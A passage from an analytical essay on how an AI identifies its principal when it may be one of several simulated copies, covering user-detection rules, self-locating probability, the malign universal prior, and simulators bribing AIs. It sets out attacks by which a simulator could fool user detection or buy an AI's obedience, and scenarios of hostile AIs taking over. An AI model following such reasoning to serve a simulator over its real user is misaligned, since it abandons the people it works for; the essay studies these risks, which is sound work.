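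Under the wording that mentions a human, Mu is never the principal, but Mu can still choose what the simulated human is like. This wording also requires a test the AI can use to tell whether something is human, and Kosoy doesn't yet have a concrete plan for a good enough classifier. How much the cases in the lower rows matter depends on how probable the AI thinks they are.

### Soto's tighter loop

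Soto's main challenge to user detection concerned the nearest-agent rule. A simulator could make tiny changes to the simulated physics in response to the AI's actions from moment to moment, and could read the AI's outputs before the simulated human sees them, perhaps by slowing the simulation down. It would then have a tighter feedback loop with the AI than the human has, so user detection would identify the simulator as the user.

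Kosoy answered that the rule should count every agent within some threshold as a user, not just the nearest one, and that the AI should discard any hypothesis with several users or none. Suppose Mu cuts its round trip to a millisecond while the simulated Alice's stays at 2 seconds. If the threshold is 5 seconds, both count as users, so the AI discards the hypothesis and ignores Mu.

Soto replied that the simulator would then try both to get inside the threshold and to push the human outside it. Kosoy said this can't work, because a simulation has to reproduce whatever the AI would see in ordinary reality, or the AI's observations will contradict it. The AI sees a person answering what it prints, so the simulation has to compute the loop in which the AI and the user respond to each other. An attacker can add a loop of its own, but it can't loosen the one between the AI and the user.

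Soto wasn't quite satisfied, because the reply seems to assume that the AI knows every detail of its surroundings. The AI can't see most of what happens in Alice's brain, for example, so a simulator could make small changes there that slow the information down. Kosoy answered that a user whose information arrives a little late is still within the threshold. In our example, Mu would have to delay the simulated Alice by more than 3 seconds to exceed it, and the AI could notice that her answers were late.

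Mu might try to hide the delay by holding back the simulated Alice's answer and, after 2 seconds, sending the copy a prediction of what she will type. The copy would see nothing odd, but a random keystroke from her would no longer reach it in time. Whether she is still the user depends on how Mu makes the prediction. Kosoy treats a program functionally equivalent to an uploaded human as the same human. If Mu predicts Alice by running a second detailed simulation of her, the prediction seems to be her action too, and she is still the user. To remove her as the user, Mu would need a predictor cruder than Alice.

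Soto also doubted more broadly that any procedure designed by humans could weed out every attack, because there are so many possible hypotheses and ways to attack. Kosoy pointed to cryptography, which has protocols that are immune to all attacks, given the assumptions of the model and some very plausible conjectures about which computations are hard. The hope is to turn the informal arguments about user detection into a theorem of that kind. I find the comparison encouraging about what is possible in principle, but such a theorem would need an exact definition of a user, which is still missing.

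The discard rule can also eliminate the correct hypothesis. If a colleague shares the keyboard with Alice, or if the writing assistant on her computer counts as an agent, base reality has two users. The AI would then discard the correct hypothesis and might keep a simulation with exactly one user. So anyone relying on this rule has to make sure that only one party qualifies when the AI starts up, as in Kosoy's picture of an AI in a room with one person. For the same reason, the rule is a poor fit for a principal that is a group.

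### A user simulated too coarsely

Kosoy found another attack more worrying than the ones Soto had described. The simulation might contain a version of the user too coarse to register as an agent.

Chalmers describes a simulation that saves effort by leaving out microscopic physics. It stores the shape, position and colour of a table and the book on top of it, but no atoms. Mu could similarly save effort on Alice by simulating only her vocabulary, her typing speed and her opinions about today's task. This coarse Alice answers within 2 seconds, so observation doesn't refute the hypothesis. But if she falls below the cutoff for being an agent and Mu is steering the conversation, Mu is the only user. The AI then keeps a hypothesis in which Mu is the principal.

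One of the two possible solutions Kosoy suggested is to define a "coarse-grained agent" and let such agents be candidates for user. The coarse Alice would then count, so the hypothesis would have two users whenever Mu was steering, and the AI would discard that hypothesis. But this looser definition might also count simple software around the real Alice as a user, and the AI would then also discard the hypothesis that it is in base reality.

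Alternatively, the problem may need no fix, because anything that imitates an agent coarsely may have to be an actual agent with a similar loss function (a measure of how bad different outcomes are for it). The coarse Alice would then count under the existing definition and would want roughly what Alice wants. Kosoy didn't claim to know this, and said that settling it would probably take more mathematics.

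The imitation seems likely to get harder with time. A few stock phrases could pass for Alice for a minute, but imitating her through a year of conversation about her work and family might require something close to a full simulation of her. So the gap looks most serious for an AI that settles on its principal early and then acts on a large scale. Unfortunately, Kosoy's definition emphasizes the AI's early history.

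### Doubles and simulators

A sensor anchor does block impostors who never touch the AI's channels. If Mu created a billion perfect doubles of Alice, all typing her exact words on unconnected keyboards, each would score zero, as Carol does with her copy of the script.

A simulator of the AI itself creates new contexts for "my", and the AI can't tell which context is its own. In Kaplan's logic, "I am here now" is true in every context, so someone who wakes up in an unfamiliar room can say it truthfully without knowing where they are. "My principal is whoever controls my sensors" is likewise true in all ten runs, so it doesn't help the AI tell which one it is in.

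## How likely the AI should think it is that it is simulated

Learning more about the world won't remove the AI's self-locating uncertainty, so it needs another way to set the probability that it is a copy.

### Two gods who know everything else

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who know every true proposition about the world they share. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more, yet he would not have learned a new proposition, because he already knew all the true ones. Lewis concluded that some beliefs ascribe a property to oneself without narrowing down which world is actual. "I am the unsimulated AI" is a belief of this kind.

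Lewis also discusses an easier case, which he takes from John Perry. An amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building without realising that they describe him and the place he is in. But he can look around, and if his reading convinces him that exactly one person sees what he now sees, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five, he can work out who and where he is. The AI can't do the same, because ten runs see what it sees.

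Robert Stalnaker rejects Lewis's case of the two gods as impossible, because he holds that any ignorance about one's own location must be ignorance of some ordinary fact. Even if he were right, the AI would still face the same practical difficulty, because none of its observations would be evidence about the missing fact.

### Dr. Evil's duplicate

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a threat that works only through this kind of ignorance. Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the moon and about to destroy the Earth when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, which is reading the same message in a replica of the battlestation. It will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies.

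He could ignore this, reasoning that he is Dr. Evil and doesn't care what happens to duplicates. But the duplicate has the same memories, so it would reason the same way and wrongly conclude that it is Dr. Evil. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil can't use his memories to tell which of the two he is, and should give each possibility a probability of 1/2.

Elga's general rule, INDIFFERENCE, is that similar predicaments deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. A predicament is a possible world together with a particular individual and time in it. Two predicaments are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals in them can't tell from the inside which one they are in. If we extend the rule to an AI, it supports the equal weights behind the figure of 9/10 in our example.

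Elga argues for the rule with a coin. Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will duplicate him overnight and will also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. When he wakes, he could be Al or the duplicate, and the coin could have landed either way. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. If he learned that he is Al, it would still be 10%, because the duplication happens whichever way the coin lands.
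3. If he learned that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, it would still be 10%.

The second claim implies that "Al and tails" is nine times as probable as "Al and heads", and the third implies the same of "duplicate and tails". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, at 45% each, and "Al and heads" has a probability of 5%. The remaining 5% goes to "duplicate and heads", so Al's probability that he is Al is exactly 50%.

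The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes is then in the position the third claim describes. Elga thinks this person has learned nothing about the coin, because somebody was going to wake in that state of mind however the coin landed.

Without the restriction to a single possible world, INDIFFERENCE would require everyone to give equal credence to being a brain in a vat, which Elga calls absurd. But nobody tells the AI that Mu exists, so suppose it gives a 10% probability to a world that contains Mu and the nine copies, and 90% to a world without Mu. INDIFFERENCE splits the 10% evenly among ten runs, so the AI's probability of being simulated is 9%. Some philosophers would first raise the 10%, because Mu's world has ten runs the AI could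 be and the other world has only one. If the AI multiplies each world's probability by its number of runs, the weights are 1 and 0.9, and the probability of being simulated is about 47%. INDIFFERENCE doesn't determine which answer is right.

Elga thinks people may reasonably give very little credence to a sceptical hypothesis that makes most of their beliefs about the world false. They can't so easily dismiss one that agrees with everything they believe about the world and changes only where they are in it. He illustrates this with Hartry Field's story of a maintenance man who dusts brains in vats and sees from a label that the program feeding them supplies the experience of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. The man has good reason to wonder whether he is one of the brains. An AI is in the same position if it is convinced that Mu is running copies of it, but not if it merely can't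 rule Mu out.

The rule also has a consequence that made Elga uncomfortable. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in his own state of mind and all to be tortured if they surrendered. The Force could have responded with thousands of its own, and he with millions. Alice's colleagues could similarly run 90 more copies under Alice's control, which would reduce Mu's share from 9 in 10 to 9 in 100. But Mu has far more computers than they do, so they should not expect to outnumber its copies for long.

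### Can ignorance produce a number?

Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga's rule confuses uncertainty with risk. A roulette player faces risk because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot the same probability. Someone wondering whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century faces uncertainty, because the evidence doesn't support any particular number. Weatherson thinks that not knowing who one is resembles the second case, and that assigning a precise probability requires a good reason.

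An agent can still treat similar predicaments alike without assigning precise numbers. Weatherson represents the agent's beliefs with a set of probability functions. Dr. Evil's probability of being Dr. Evil might then range from 0.2 to 0.8, and so might his probability of being the duplicate.

For the ten runs, the set could contain a function that gives one run a probability of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05, the nine functions that each give 0.55 to a different run instead, and every mixture of these ten. The set treats all the runs alike, but the AI's probability of being simulated now ranges from 0.45 to 0.95. If the AI's rule is to serve whoever most probably controls its keystrokes, the rule doesn't determine whom to serve, because Alice is more probable under some functions in the set and Mu is more probable under others.

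Weatherson rejects Elga's third claim for a similar reason. In his example, Mack rolls a fair die to choose which horse to bet on. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. She then hears that Mack won. Before, she gave "the die landed 2" a probability of 1/6, but now it is true exactly when horse 2 won, and she has no idea how likely that was. Similarly, when someone wakes in Elga's variant, "the coin landed heads" becomes true exactly when "I am Al" is, so their belief about the coin may become as vague as their belief about being Al. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) go further and argue that Elga's treatment of this variant is circular, because it needs an assertion that is justified only for someone who already accepts the indifference principle.

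Equal splitting also fails when there are infinitely many duplicates. In an example of Weatherson's, Dr. Evil makes infinitely many copies of a woman called Morgan and gives each a hidden serial number. If all the numbers are equally probable, each has probability zero, yet Morgan is certain to have one of them. This violates standard probability theory, which requires the probabilities of the separate numbers to add up to 1. Dr. Evil also makes every copy immortal, wipes its memory every fifty years, and records the number of wipes. Morgan asks whether her serial number is at least as large as her number of wipes. If she supposes that her serial number is 57, only 58 possible counts (0 to 57) make the answer yes and infinitely many make it no, so the probability is 0. If she supposes that the count is 68, only finitely many serial numbers are too small, so the probability is 1.

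All ten runs execute the same code on the same inputs, so they compute the same probability of being simulated. This is true even if two agents with the same experiences can have different evidence. On some theories of knowledge, the unsimulated AI's evidence includes the fact that Alice is at a real keyboard, which rules out its being a copy. But whichever theory is right, the unsimulated AI can be confident that it isn't a copy only if the copies are equally confident.

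### Charging each copy for its description

A simplicity prior avoids both the equal split and the trouble with infinity. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. In the best-known version, the Solomonoff or universal prior, the hypotheses are computer programs. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that each program is weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and a string of data is scored by adding up the weights of all the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, one compares the total for 01010 with the total for 01011. Although there are infinitely many programs, the sum stays finite because long ones get so little weight.

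For the AI in Alice's office, the string is everything its sensors have recorded. One program runs the laws of physics from the beginning, finds Alice's keyboard and prints what reaches the AI. Another runs the same physics, finds one of the copies in Mu's computer and prints what reaches that copy. Suppose the second kind of program is 10 bits longer. Each copy then has 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024, of the unsimulated AI's weight. With nine copies, the odds of being simulated are 9 to 1024, so the probability is 9/1033, or about 0.9%.

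So the same ten runs give 90% by counting and less than 1% by description length. Counting is the special case in which the charge is zero. For n copies with a charge of c bits each, the odds are

n × 2^(−c) to 1

| Charge per copy | Odds of being simulated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −10 bits | 9,216 to 1 | 99.99% |
| 0 bits | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 3 bits | 9 to 8 | 53% |
| 4 bits | 9 to 16 | 36% |
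| 10 bits | 9 to 1,024 | 0.9% |
| 20 bits | 9 to 1,048,576 | 0.0009% |

An AI that serves the likeliest candidate works for Mu at 3 bits and for Alice at 4.

Nobody can estimate the complexity penalty that precisely. Xu estimates that a universe that gives rise to agents with preferences has a complexity of 10 to 1,000 bytes, a range of almost 8,000 bits. Program length also depends on the programming language. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid on which patterns grow and move, take 6 bytes in some languages and up to 96 in others. Changing the language would change the length of both kinds of program, but we have no reason to expect the two changes to match to within a few bits.

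The table also assumes that the charge stays fixed when Mu adds copies. That is reasonable if the program picks out a copy by its coordinates in space and time, since one set of coordinates is about as long as another. Mu could then get back to 90% despite a 10-bit charge by running 9,216 copies. But if the program picks out a copy by number, as "Mu's copy number k", each doubling of the copies adds a bit to the charge. That halves the weight of each copy, so their total weight stays the same.

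### Why a simulator might be the shorter description

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior probably doesn't penalise the hypothesis that the AI is simulated, and may favour it, even though a simulation seems to need everything that base reality needs plus a simulator.

Xu describes a toy programming language that shows how a roundabout program can be the shortest. It is ordinary Python, except that the programmer has to type every character of a command ten times. The language keeps Python's "exec" command, which runs any text in quotation marks as normal code. The shortest version of almost any long program therefore repeats only the characters of "exec" and puts everything else in quotation marks. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts Alice's keystrokes might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants predict them.

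Christiano's argument goes roughly like this:

1. The honest description of a sensor's data is long. Even if the laws of physics are short, the program has to pick out Earth from all the other planets, this sensor from everything on Earth, and the way the sensor turns events into bits.
2. A program for some simple universe where intelligent life evolves can be very short. Given enough time, that life may control most of its universe.
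3. Some of these beings may realise that their universe is simple enough to have weight in the universal prior. They can work out which of its regions a short program would read from, and write messages there.
4. They want influence over other universes, so they look for important decisions that depend on the universal prior and write out the data that those decision-makers will see. Their program never has to specify Alice's keyboard, because they choose it as a target themselves.
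5. They predict correctly until their program has enough weight, and then change a prediction at a moment when this gets them something they want.

Xu gives rough numbers for the second and fourth steps. A version of the Game of Life with a suitable starting pattern and a rule for reading from it might take about 16 bytes to specify. The beings also gain by ignoring everybody they can't usefully influence. Perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours them, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies their weight by a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. If the 10-bit charge in our example leaves out this gain, the corrected charge is between −20 and −30 bits, and the AI should be almost certain that it is simulated. These numbers are guesses, though, and Xu presents them as such.

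A program that predicts well and later turns hostile need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because the hostility comes from the beings' own plans, which the simple universe produces without any added code. Conflicting simulators also don't necessarily cancel out. One universe may be simpler than its rivals by enough to dominate, or a hundred equal rivals could agree to each intervene with a 1% chance, so that one of them at a time gets its way.

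A stronger objection is that beings inside a program can't observe how it produces its output, so they don't know which part of their universe to write on. Christiano answers that they can write on many likely places at once, and that a randomly chosen way of reading data out of a universe is even less likely to land on one particular camera on Earth. This is plausible, but it assumes that the beings will put a lot of effort into messages that they never see anyone receive.

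The universal prior is also uncomputable, so no program can calculate it exactly. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* concludes that the beings therefore can't simulate anyone who literally uses it. Alice's colleagues couldn't build an AI that literally uses it either. But realistic AIs still face the problem. Any AI has to model a world much bigger than itself, so it has to reason in general terms about what is probably out there. If it finds a compelling reason to think that Mu runs copies of it, it may conclude that it is probably one of them without calculating any description lengths.

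### Predictoria and Adversaria

Cole Wyeth, who studies idealised learning agents, at first rejected Christiano's argument. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied by directly comparing the two descriptions, and Wyeth quotes the reply in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). In Dai's comparison, Predictoria is a universe where somebody uses the universal prior to make predictions. Adversaria has the same laws of physics but a different starting state, and a civilisation that has spread through it runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. For simplicity, Dai imagines each simulation as a full-scale physical reconstruction with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments.

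Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x given y) for the length when y is already available. The two descriptions have these lengths:

real Predictoria: K(physics) + K(Predictoria's start given physics) + K(pointer to the planet)

one simulation: K(physics) + K(Adversaria's start given physics) + K(pointer to the simulation)

The first terms are identical. Adversaria's civilisation and its machines need no further description, because they develop from the starting state. If the other terms are also about equal, the penalty per copy is close to zero and the result from counting returns, so the real Predictoria has about one chance in a trillion. Dai adds that Adversaria can stop each simulation some time after interfering in it and start a new one from an untouched simulation, so Predictoria's long record of normal physics isn't evidence against the simulators.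 The simulations get less weight, however, if very few civilisations like Predictoria ever become like Adversaria.

Wyeth came to think that Adversaria has an advantage, having first thought that it gained nothing because its pointer to a simulation has to specify a planet just as the honest pointer does. The universal prior does not include the assumption that it is running on a computer. Under this prior, the data might as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from the sensors of something that thinks. Adversaria avoids most of those bits because it simulates only decision-makers.

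The answer then depends on whether those bits outnumber the bits needed to specify Adversaria's physics. Wyeth doesn't know, but expects they can't do so by much. A predictor that assumed it was part of the world and that some machine must be running it wouldn't give Adversaria this advantage. Kosoy and Appel's physicalism is an attempt at such a predictor.

Wyeth still lists a good many things that have to go right for Adversaria:

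- Its physics and starting state must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there by itself. If the program had to specify intelligence directly, pointing at the predictor in Predictoria would be shorter.
- Life must appear fairly early, because pointing to a very late time may take too many bits.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit, and must have a lot of computing power to spare for it.
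- They may have to coordinate with other would-be simulators, which is difficult if none of them can calculate the universal prior.
- Predictoria must itself be computable and preferably simple, and somebody there must be able to work out what Adversaria wants.

Even if all this holds, Adversaria does not start out drastically more probable than the alternatives, and it becomes less probable over time. The program has to specify the moment when the simulator interferes, and only a few moments have short descriptions. For instance, there are fewer than 2,048 programs of 10 bits or less, so they can pick out fewer than 2,048 moments in all of history. As such moments pass without interference, Predictoria gradually learns that it isn't in a simulation of that type. Wyeth admits that this may take many years, and that fear of Adversaria could affect important decisions in the meantime.

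Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and that an AI using some approximation to it may or may not have the problem. That seems a fair reading of the argument about other universes, but it is less reassuring about Mu, which lives in the same universe as Alice. Both descriptions then share their physics and starting state, and Mu only needs to be interested in a distant part of its own universe, not in other universes. Most of Mu's remaining obstacles concern how well it can guess what Alice's colleagues will build.

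### Must the simulator guess right?

In our example, Mu has somehow produced exact copies of an AI it has never encountered. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks such schemes fail at this step. A simulator doesn't know which AIs exist elsewhere, so it has to spread its simulations over all the AIs that might exist.

Suppose Mu can narrow Alice's AI down to 1,024 equally likely designs and simulates nine of them at random. The expected number of copies of Alice's AI is then 9/1,024, so the odds that the AI is simulated are 9 to 1,024, the same as with a 10-bit penalty on simulated copies. The penalty can therefore measure how much Mu doesn't know about the AI's design. Each further bit that Mu is missing doubles the number of simulations it has to run for the same odds. If Mu were missing 100 bits, it would need about 10³⁰ simulations to reach even odds.

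David Matolcsi, whose scheme for bargaining with a hostile AI relies on such simulations, replied that the AI is missing the same information. Suppose there are 1,024,000 worlds like Alice's, with each design built in 1,000 of them, and each world has its own Mu that simulates nine designs at random. Any particular design is then built 1,000 times and simulated about 9,000 times. An AI with that design should assign a probability of 9/10 to being simulated, even though each Mu very likely didn't simulate the AI built in its own world. The design's improbability lowers the probability of both hypotheses by the same factor, so it doesn't change the odds between them.

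Matolcsi makes the same point with a simpler example. Suppose that half of all civilisations succeed in aligning their AI, and each of these runs two simulations of a world where the AI takes over. Out of 100 civilisations, 50 lose control to a real AI, and the other 50 run 100 simulations between them. A young AI that has just taken over, and knows only this, should assign a probability of 2/3 to being simulated. It will later learn many particular facts, such as the strength of gravity and its creator's name. But it can't tell whether each fact is more likely in a simulation or in base reality, so Matolcsi thinks its probability should stay at 2/3.

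The cancellation works only if simulators and nature produce the same mixture of AIs, and Soares doubts they would. He compares the problem to a gas that was once compressed in the corner of a box and has long since spread out. Inventing a plausible arrangement of the particles today is far easier than picking one of the rare arrangements that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, Mu can easily invent an AI that looks plausible and has a plausible history, but it may be one that the laws of physics would never have produced from the early universe.

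This can make a large difference. Suppose nature can produce only 1,024 designs, while Mu picks its nine from 1,048,576 that look equally good. In each world, a design on nature's list is built with probability 1/1,024, and the expected number of simulations of it is 9/1,048,576, so the odds of being simulated are again 9 to 1,024. An AI that found its design on nature's list would therefore be nearly sure that it is real. An AI that couldn't check would have to go by the overall totals, which are still nine simulations for each AI that somebody built.

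Soares accepts that an AI can't run the universe forward to check whether its past is orderly, but thinks it may reasonably assume that it is, because no other explanation of its observations is nearly as simple. Matolcsi answers that simulators could let life evolve on a distant planet and watch until it builds an AI, which would have the right kind of past. Soares thinks a simulation must begin about as far back as nature did to match nature's mixture, which would require many more resources. Neither convinced the other, and at one point each was willing to bet $100 on the verdict of a panel of judges.

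Matolcsi's argument seems stronger for a young AI, which knows very little about what else the universe could have produced. A more advanced AI might recognise errors in a simulated history, so Mu would need much better guesses to keep fooling it. In its first week, the same AI could therefore think it 90% likely that Mu is simulating it, and some years later less than 1% likely. If the sensor anchor fixes the principal early, the principal would already be settled by then. Some people think neither probability should decide whom the AI serves, because its choices matter far more in Alice's world than inside Mu's computers.

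## Giving weight only to the unsimulated world

An AI can believe that it is probably one of Mu's copies and still act as if Alice were at the keyboard. Two arguments support this, and people often confuse them. The first is stakes weighting, which weights each possible situation by its probability times how much the choice matters there. Simulated copies still count, but they control so little that they rarely change the AI's decision. The second is to change the AI's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, so that simulated worlds score zero. The difference matters when Mu offers the copies a reward. Under stakes weighting, a large enough reward can outweigh the stakes in Alice's world, but it has no effect if simulated worlds always score zero.

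### Probability times stakes

Suppose for now that the AI already knows what it values and can measure it in units, such as years of healthy life. It can carry on with its own work or do what Mu wants. If it is unsimulated, carrying on is better by 1,000 units, because a capable AI in Alice's world could affect many people for a long time. If it is a copy, obeying Mu is better by 1 unit, perhaps because Mu lets obedient copies run a little longer. At a 90% probability of being a copy, the two options are worth

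carrying on: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

obeying Mu: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Carrying on outweighs obeying Mu by about 111 to 1, even though the AI still thinks it is probably a copy. It would obey Mu only if it were more than 99.9% sure that it was a copy.

The numbers are invented, but there is a reason to expect such a gap. In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, AI safety researcher Lukas Finnveden points out that simulating a planet with little technology takes far less computation than simulating the colonisation of galaxies, so most simulations probably end early.

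In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), Matolcsi tells a story about an AI that ignores stakes. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilisation and asks an honest, superintelligent Oracle whether the President will look back with more approval in ten years if humanity goes to war or if it gives in. By any normal calculation the answer is war. But the Oracle reasons that simulations of such moments take little compute and probably outnumber real ones. The most likely simulators, it concludes, have values closer to the aliens' and would show a disapproving President to any simulated Oracle that recommended war. So it predicts that giving in will please the President more, and humanity gives up the territory.

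Matolcsi finds two mistakes here. One is overlooking that the Oracle and the humans have different evidence. A poor farmer on a surrendered planet objects that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an Oracle, so on his evidence base reality is much more likely. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. But correcting this mistake wouldn't be enough, because simulating everyone on Earth would still be worth the resources to someone who could influence the future of a whole universe by doing it.

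Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for a probability instead of an expected value, and applies the same reasoning to a personal case. Someone writing about simulations, alone in a small room, may well be in a short-lived branch that some civilisation is running to learn what people think about the subject. Matolcsi sees a decent chance that a thank-you message will appear in the sky before the branch ends, but would not bet $100 on it, because money is worthless to someone about to be switched off. Money is worth most in base reality, so Matolcsi bets more or less as if living there.

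An AI that serves whoever most probably controls its keystrokes makes the same mistake as the Oracle. The AI picks Mu because Mu controls the keystrokes in nine runs out of ten, without considering that its choice matters only in the tenth.

### What could close the gap

The ratio of 1,000 to 1 assumes a goal that benefits from more and more resources. An AI might instead want only to finish one calculation, worth 1 unit wherever it happens. If Mu lets a copy finish only when it obeys, obeying is worth 0.9 and carrying on is worth 0.1. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi expects to get better terms from AIs of this kind, which want to survive or complete a bounded task, than from one that wants as many paperclips as possible. So an AI with modest goals may be easier for Mu to win over than an ambitious one.

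The number of copies matters too. If every run has equal weight, 1,000 simulated copies with 1 unit at stake in each matter as much as one unsimulated AI with 1,000 units at stake. Finnveden allows for an exception when there are enough simulations to outweigh the larger effects available in base reality.

Mu can also raise the stakes in each copy by paying for obedience. With nine copies, obeying breaks even when 0.9 times the stake in each copy equals 100, so the stake has to be about 111 units. One unit is there already, and Mu has to add a little over 110. The required stake changes if describing a copy takes more or fewer bits than describing the unsimulated AI:

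| Charge per copy | Probability of being a copy | Stake needed in each copy |
|---|---|---|
| −10 bits | 99.99% | 0.11 units |
| 0 bits | 90% | 111 units |
| 3 bits | 53% | 889 units |
| 10 bits | 0.9% | 113,778 units |

In the first row, the one unit already at stake is more than enough to make the AI obey Mu without any payment. A stakes ratio of 1,000 to 1 can only offset a prior that favours simulations by up to about 10 bits.

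When the charge is zero, the nine stakes of about 111 units add up to 1,000, which is what the AI would lose by obeying Mu in Alice's world. If Mu ran 90 copies, each would need only about 11 units, but the total would be the same. So once the stakes in each copy come mainly from Mu's payments, running more copies doesn't reduce the total Mu must offer to get the AI to obey. This fits what Soares told Matolcsi in the comments, that what matters is whether the simulators have enough to offer, not how many simulations they run.

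Under stakes weighting, Mu therefore has to offer the AI roughly as much value as the AI would give up by serving Mu. This is better than letting Mu gain control by running nine simulations that take little compute, but it may not help Alice much. The value is measured by what the AI cares about, and Mu might be able to provide a year of healthy life with almost no effort. Mu may also want Alice's region of space for reasons that make it worth more to Mu than 1,000 units are to the AI.

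### Would the payments work?

Matolcsi proposes using such rewards for a good purpose, by giving simulated AIs ten planets for sparing humanity. The planets are in the simulators' own universe, so the size of the simulation doesn't limit the reward.

For this reason Matolcsi was at first unconvinced that people should act as if they were in base reality. The simulators' universe might be so much bigger than ours that a tiny fraction of it would be worth more than everything we could reach. Suppose it contains a trillion units and the simulators give a billionth of it to each AI that cooperates. Each copy then gets 1,000 units, so cooperating is worth 900, compared with 100 for not cooperating.

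Seven weeks later, in a footnote to the post about the Oracle, Matolcsi raised the same possibility and answered that the bigger universe presumably has unsimulated AIs too, whose decisions matter even more than the rewards. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the AI is one of them, with a trillion units depending on its choice, that chance alone is worth a million units. Matolcsi offers this as a first approximation, and it seems reasonable, provided that the AI can't rule out being in the bigger universe and the simulators don't give away most of that universe.

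The comments on the original proposal contain several objections, and some of them would apply to Mu as well.

Wei Dai doubted that anyone alive today can commit their successors to pay. A child might promise to spend any future fortune on comic books, but the adult would ignore the promise. The AI doesn't need to be sure of being paid, though. With ten planets to gain, one to lose and a 90% probability of being in the simulation, cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of payment is above about 1.1%. Similarly, Mu's offer may work even if Mu probably won't pay, provided the reward is large enough.

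Lucius Bushnaq objected that an AI that took over could run its own simulations, in which young AIs do as they please without consequences. If humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning and would run a million simulations if it did, the expected number of human-run simulations is 1,000. An AI that almost always wins needs to run only about 100,000 simulations to account for 99% of the total. Its younger self, knowing this, could be confident that nobody will reward it for sparing humans. Matolcsi replied that the reward takes more resources than the simulations. Some people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, and an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't find it worthwhile to offer more than they would.

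Matolcsi's reply also applies if Alice's colleagues run extra copies of their own to dilute Mu's, because Mu could respond by rewarding each copy more.

Soares's main doubt was whether the humans who succeed would have enough resources to trade on behalf of those who fail. If humanity's success required 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, the survivors would be so rare that they could hardly buy the others a single star with everything they owned. This may well limit the scheme as a defence, but it doesn't limit Mu, because in our example Mu exists and is rich, and its existence doesn't depend on Alice's colleagues having been lucky.

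Soares also thought that a sensible AI would regard the simulations as a threat and ignore them, because an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them. Matolcsi answered that the scheme is an offer, since an AI that refuses still gets a server to live on. This answer matters to a designer who builds an AI to ignore threats, because Mu can make offers too.

Another commenter, Lao Mein, argued that an AI that accepts this sort of reasoning won't last long, because anyone who learns of the weakness can exploit it with a large enough promise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related point about AIs that simulators can win over just by running many copies. Many simulators would try, and they would outbid each other until they gained little from exploiting the AI. That would be good for the AI's goals, but Alice would still lose the AI to whichever simulator bid the most.

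A simulator also has to work out what a hostile AI would give up by sparing humanity. This may be more than a planet, because sparing humanity could delay the AI's expansion into space. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay makes about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently unreachable. Allowing for rival civilisations, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. That is a small share but far more than ten planets, so Matolcsi would increase the reward for an AI that cared about the loss.

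While the two were settling the terms of their bet, Soares conceded that simulators could largely match nature's mixture of AIs by watching for real alien species about to launch an AI. A hostile AI should then be willing to take the deal if the simulations were convincing enough. The same concession makes Mu more plausible.

### Scoring simulated worlds at zero

An AI that accepted the second argument for acting as if Alice were at the keyboard could not be bribed. If it gives simulated worlds no weight, Mu can offer a million units inside each copy and the AI will still carry on with its own work. Soares relied on a similar idea when he told Matolcsi that the scheme doesn't work on AIs that care about the universe beyond their senses.

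But "ignore simulated worlds" can mean two things. The AI might value only what exists in base reality, even if it makes the choice inside a simulation. Or it might value only the effects its choice has if it is unsimulated. Matolcsi's ten planets count under the first reading because they exist in base reality, but not under the second, because a simulated AI earns them.

Suppose Mu gives a reward of 200 units to each copy that obeys. If the reward counts, obeying is worth 0.9 × 200 = 180, compared with 100 for carrying on.

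| What the AI values | Mu pays inside the copy | Mu pays in base reality |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, weighted by stakes | Obeys Mu | Obeys Mu |
| Only what exists in base reality | Carries on | Obeys Mu |
| Only the effects of its choice if it is unsimulated | Carries on | Carries on |

Only the last rule stops both kinds of reward. It is also the strangest of the three, because the AI would turn down a real benefit it could obtain.

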